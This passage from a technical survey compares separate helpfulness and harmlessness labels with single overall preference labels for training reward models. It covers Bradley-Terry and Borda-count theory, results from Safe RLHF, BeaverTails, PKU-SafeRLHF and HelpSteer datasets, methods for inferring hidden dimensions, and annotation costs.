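B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to every other response. B leads only because the dataset includes C, the bare refusal that everyone ranks below B. Without C, the averages would be 55% for A, 50% for D and 45% for B, and the reward model would score A, the spying instructions, highest, even though the annotators' values had not changed.

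The result follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Training stops when a small change to any score no longer reduces the loss, which happens when, for every response a,

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The left side adds up the model's predicted wins for a against each other response b, and the right side adds up the actual win rates. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response with the highest win rate must have the highest score.

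The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model is trained on a few pairs per prompt and has to generalise, so it may depart from the Borda ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that the voting analogy is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless different responses and the data changes as the model does.

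#### Strong preferences

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A few customers need that information badly. The reward model learns to give responses that mention the grant a low score, because most of the comparisons reflect the majority's preference.

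In effect, each annotator contributes only a response's percentile in their own ranking. A disastrous answer and a poor one can therefore count almost equally against a policy if both are near the bottom. This also limits the influence of people with extreme views, which may be desirable. The paper proves that no training method can always recover people's average valuation from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry ranking does match the average if the disagreement is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. This condition probably fails for dangerous requests, because people disagree more about some answers than others.

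Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants B to win could vote against A in every pair, even in pairs where they prefer A.

#### How much separate labels would help

Pan and colleagues analysed MultiPref and found that annotators disagreed about the dimensions themselves, so separate labels don't fully solve the problem. They would if annotators differed only in how they weighted the dimensions, as in the example above, because everyone would then give the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels and the developer could choose the weights openly. A reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons still combines different people's ideas of helpfulness by something like Borda count. A model trained on ratings with squared error avoids this particular problem because it learns the average rating.

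Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to test the effect of pooling labels. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Correct on helpfulness comparisons |
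|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model ranked the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, even though half of its training data was about avoiding harm. The harmlessness model almost never did so, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova found the same kind of compromise in their mixed models.

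The experiment shows a drawback of pooling two kinds of label without recording which is which. It doesn't test overall judgements, because no annotator in HH-RLHF weighed helpfulness against harmlessness on the same pair. It also leaves out the obvious alternative of adding the two specialised models' scores.

### Three direct comparisons

Researchers at Peking University have compared separate and overall labels directly in three related projects.

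#### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues took the responses from their first round of training and had annotators label them again, this time with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness. When the researchers checked a tenth of the data, they approved fewer than 80% of the overall labels, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones.

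If annotators make independent mistakes, as assumed earlier, a single annotator would match the majority view about 74% of the time on overall preferences, compared with 81% on helpfulness and 79% on harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues then trained a policy on the overall preferences. According to GPT-4's judgements, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

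#### BeaverTails

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had annotators rank responses by a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a policy on those rankings. They compared it with policies trained in other ways, including two that replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each policy beat the starting model, Alpaca-7B.

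| Labels and training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels, Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Separate labels, cost from the highest classifier probability | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Separate labels, cost from the average classifier probability | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Overall labels, PPO | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| HH-RLHF labels, PPO | 64.93% | 66.21% |

Safe RLHF beat the policy trained on overall labels by 20 percentage points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. The two classifier versions also measured harm separately and used the same Lagrangian training, but both did worse on harmlessness than the policy trained on overall labels. So separating the dimensions was not enough, and the large gain depended on people comparing how harmful the responses were. This fits Dai and colleagues' result with a safety classifier.

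#### PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of label for the same pairs. Ji and colleagues used them to train three Alpaca models based on successive generations of Llama. They trained a third set of policies on the separate labels from BeaverTails. Each figure is a win rate against the corresponding starting model, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
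|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels gave better results in all six comparisons. The average advantage was about 5 points on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness, much smaller than in BeaverTails. For Alpaca 1, the difference in harmlessness was only 0.4 points.

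The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the type of label. Training on overall labels from PKU-SafeRLHF beat training on separate labels from BeaverTails in every comparison, once by almost 25 points. PKU-SafeRLHF is newer and has more varied prompts, cleaner responses and labels checked with GPT-4's help. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from better responses and quality control than from a second set of labels.

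### What else changed

None of the three projects isolates the effect of the labels, because each also changed the training method. The policies with overall labels used ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward, while those with separate labels used Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm during training. Some or all of the improvement could come from that adjustment. It requires separate labels, so the results can still help a developer choose between the two complete systems.

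A cleaner experiment would train a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, train a policy on a fixed weighted sum of their scores, and compare it with a policy trained on overall labels by the same algorithm. Dai and colleagues trained such fixed-weight policies, but they discuss them as alternatives to Safe RLHF, not to the policy trained on overall labels.

The systems with separate labels also had more information about each pair: a helpfulness comparison, a harmlessness comparison and two safety labels, instead of one overall preference. In a fair test, the developer would spend the same amount on each system, perhaps by collecting overall labels for more pairs.

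The BeaverTails result is also weaker because GPT-4 was the judge. Most of the prompts invite harmful answers, and if GPT-4 is reluctant to call a harmful answer helpful, a safer policy will win on both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 also judged the Safe RLHF comparison. Human judges found large improvements in the finished Safe RLHF models, but they didn't judge the policy trained on overall labels.

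The higher agreement in Safe RLHF may not carry over to other projects either. Annotators for the full BeaverTails dataset followed nearly the same procedure, but their agreement on each dimension was only about 61% to 62%, close to the figure for overall preferences in Safe RLHF. The comparison within Safe RLHF is more informative because it used the same responses for both kinds of label. Still, agreement on separate labels differed between the two projects by about as much as agreement on separate and overall labels differed within Safe RLHF. The BeaverTails policies don't provide evidence on this question, because the researchers trained them on a smaller release in which only one person labelled each question-answer pair.

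### The case for a single judgement

Outside safety, the evidence for separate labels is weaker. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of label on the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated both responses on the five HelpSteer2 dimensions. They then chose the better response overall, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice. They could reject both responses but could not choose a tie.

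The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, on different parts of this data.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Overall preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Overall preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then overall preferences with the ordinary loss | 92.7 |
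| Helpfulness rating, then overall preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The model trained only on helpfulness did slightly better than the one trained on all five dimensions. Wang and colleagues point out that the helpfulness-only model is also simpler to use, since a developer doesn't have to combine five scores that may conflict.

Adding overall preferences raised the score to 93.7, but only when the loss took account of their strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

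loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A "much better" pair has three times as much influence as a "slightly better" one. Training on the added preferences with the ordinary loss lowered the score. Kaufmann and colleagues found that using the stated strength of preferences in MultiPref helped little. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the preference strength m is a rounded average of three people's answers, so it also reflects how much they agreed.

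The gap between 92.4 and 93.0 could easily be due to chance, because a score near 93 on 2,985 test prompts has a standard error of about half a point. Four extra ratings per response brought no visible benefit on this benchmark, though the result doesn't show that extra dimensions do harm.

We would expect this from these dimensions. Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is close to an overall judgement. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference. Correctness adds little beyond helpfulness, and complexity and verbosity describe a response without rating its quality. The dataset has no harm dimension and no unsafe content, so we can learn little from the experiment about dimensions that conflict sharply.

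The overall preferences did contain some new information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better, and a comparison can record that difference.

#### Writing the weights into the instructions

Guidelines for overall labels can set how much each quality matters, so that annotators don't each have to decide for themselves. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines list four qualities in order of priority: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If two qualities conflict, annotators should favour the one higher on the list. A correct but plain answer should therefore beat a well-formatted answer with a factual error.

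If annotators follow the list, most of the weights are no longer hidden, because the developer has chosen the order of the criteria. That order is then fixed in the data, so putting clarity above formatting would require new labels.

The instructions alone did not produce consistent labels. Agreement on the raw preferences was moderate, with a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest annotators' answers for each pair and removed about a tenth of the pairs because those answers still differed too much. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. The HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings reached 0.791 after similar filtering. This suggests that overall preferences on ordinary prompts can be at least as consistent as separate ratings, although the scales differ and the preferences went through one more filter.

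### HelpSteer3-Preference

For its next dataset, Nvidia asked annotators for overall preferences without the five ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, more than four times as many as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five people judged each pair on the same scale as before and explained their choice in one or two sentences.

The researchers built the dataset mainly to cover harder and more varied tasks. They added science, programming and 13 languages other than English, and recruited people with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The researchers again filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses.

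They also replaced RewardBench with two harder benchmarks, because the best models scored above 95% on it and some of its answers had features that revealed which was correct. RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognise a correct response when the wrong one is longer or better formatted, and JudgeBench tests judgements about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. These are results for Bradley-Terry models with 70 billion parameters, all from May 2025.

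| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code only | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| Nvidia's earlier reward model | 70.7% | 48.0% | 66.9% |

The best previously reported reward models had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. Good overall labels can therefore produce strong reward models without separate ratings. Models that wrote a critique before giving a score did better still, reaching 85.5% and 78.6% when the researchers averaged 32 attempts. However, each attempt took more than 100 times as much computation.

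The last row of the table shows the final model from HelpSteer2-Preference, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench after a further adjustment to its parameters. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, it was correct slightly less than half the time, because the wrong responses were longer or better formatted. A gap of 0.6 points on RewardBench may therefore be weak evidence of which labels teach a model to recognise quality.

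#### Mixed qualities in the coding labels

The coding results illustrate a problem with overall labels. The researchers told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The model trained only on the coding comparisons scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's coding questions, while a model trained only on the science comparisons scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coding model scored lower because RM-Bench tests only correctness, while their annotators also considered readability.

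A developer who has only overall labels must collect new data or add another dataset about correctness to run this test. If the labels had scored correctness and readability separately, the developer could have used the correctness scores.

Length is a similar problem. When both responses were concise, the model trained on the English parts chose correctly 84.6% of the time. When the wrong response was long and the right one was concise, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models learned from overall preferences, so training on these labels doesn't always make a model strongly favour long responses.

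Higher benchmark accuracy didn't guarantee a better policy. The multilingual reward model did better than the English one on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 87.0 for the policy trained with the English model. A language model graded the Arena Hard responses, so its bias toward certain styles may have affected the result.

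### Recovering dimensions from overall labels

Researchers have tried to get some of the benefits of separate labels without collecting them. This is difficult because many combinations of weights can explain the same choice. In the invented scores from the earlier weighted-sum example, A is 2 points more helpful than B and 4 points less harmless. If 60% of annotators prefer B overall, the Bradley-Terry difference is 0.4 in B's favour. A weight of 0.2 on each dimension explains this (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4), but so does a weight of 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness (2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4). Other pairs can show which weights are right only if the ratio between their helpfulness and harmlessness differences is not the same. This approach also needs a source of scores for each dimension.

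#### Dimensions named by a language model

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gets those scores from a language model and estimates the weights from people's overall choices.

1. The language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends of the scale.
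3. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores.
4. The researchers represent each option as a list of numbers, and find the direction in that space that best predicts the scores on each dimension.
5. They use a person's overall choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each direction.

The method works best when the choices in a domain depend on a few recognisable qualities. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. Letting people correct what the model had inferred about them improved accuracy further.

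The named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test predictions of people's choices between chatbot responses. The dimensions also depend on what the language model identifies as a good reason. If it doesn't mention a third party's privacy, the method can't estimate how much people care about it.

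#### Adding simple measurements

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) treated HH-RLHF as a single set of preferences and gave reward models four extra measurements of each response, which they chose themselves: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how similar it was to the prompt. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separated preferred from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All ten models they tested scored below 0.74 without the extra measurements, and the best reached 0.84 with them.

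The models had evidently failed to learn some useful patterns from the text alone. But these measurements can't replace human labels. A refusal detector doesn't distinguish a thoughtful refusal from an unnecessary one, and polite instructions for spying would probably get a low toxicity score. In HH-RLHF, a refusal also suggests that the pair came from the harmlessness half, so adding these measurements may strengthen the shortcut that the dataset already encourages.

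#### Detecting disagreement without naming it

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that looks for signs of hidden context without trying to identify it. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the range has an average μ and a spread s, and the loss for a pair is

loss = −log Φ( (μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(s_chosen² + s_rejected²) )

where Φ, like the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If annotators prefer a response in some comparisons and reject it in similar ones, the model can explain this by giving the response a wide spread.

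The method detected the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained it on helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both.

As with Dorka's reward model, a developer can then favour caution by judging each response by the low end of its range. With another version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, this reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model preferred the harmful response from 25.1% for the ordinary pooled model to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end of the range, since the new model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when the researchers used the average score instead.

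The method needs no record of which dimension each label concerns, so it can help with already pooled data. A wide range of scores for a response shows that people's judgements conflict, but not whether they conflict over harm, truth or style. A developer can treat such responses more cautiously, but can't give more weight to one side of the conflict.

### The cost of labelling a pair

The number of judgements that developers pay for varies widely between datasets.

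| Dataset | Each annotator's work on a pair | Annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | One overall preference and a short explanation | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | Three comparisons, one overall preference and an explanation | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Ten ratings, five for each response | At least 3 |
| BeaverTails | Two safety labels, plus the pair's share of two rankings | 3.3 on average for safety labels |

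Counting judgements exaggerates the difference in cost, because annotators read both responses whatever the question. Dai and colleagues paid crowdworkers an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, and Ji and colleagues paid $8.02 to $9.07 for PKU-SafeRLHF. If reading a pair takes three minutes, each comparison another half a minute and each safety label a minute, then at $8 an hour the reading costs 40 cents, each comparison about 7 cents and each safety label about 13 cents. These times are guesses.

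| Labels for one pair | Time | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 3.5 minutes | $0.47 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, same annotator | 4 minutes | $0.53 |
| The same, plus two safety labels | 6 minutes | $0.80 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, different annotators | 7 minutes | $0.93 |

Having the same person compare responses on a second dimension adds little to the cost of labelling. Using a different person for each of the two dimensions would help prevent a halo effect, but it costs twice as much as collecting one overall preference. Separate labels don't necessarily take longer to collect. In Fine-Grained RLHF, marking errors took about as long as giving overall preferences.

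A developer could instead pay several people to give an overall preference on each comparison. If one annotator matches the majority view 74% of the time, as the Safe RLHF figures imply, the majority of three annotators would match it about 83% of the time. That is slightly better than the 81% for a single helpfulness label, but three people have to read the responses instead of one. If those figures are typical, asking narrower questions is a cheaper way to get consistent labels.

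Separate labels can also save money if developers later want a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Collecting new overall preferences for the about 166,800 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF would cost about $78,000 in wages, at $0.47 per pair, while changing the weight on the existing separate labels would require no new annotation.

The choice between separate labels and one overall judgement matters more when annotation requires specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference required its science annotators to have relevant degrees and its programming annotators to have software engineering experience. Someone who gives an overall preference between two answers about chemistry needs to understand the chemistry, even if the answers differ mainly in tone or safety. With separate labels, a developer could pay chemists to judge correctness and have less specialised annotators judge the rest.
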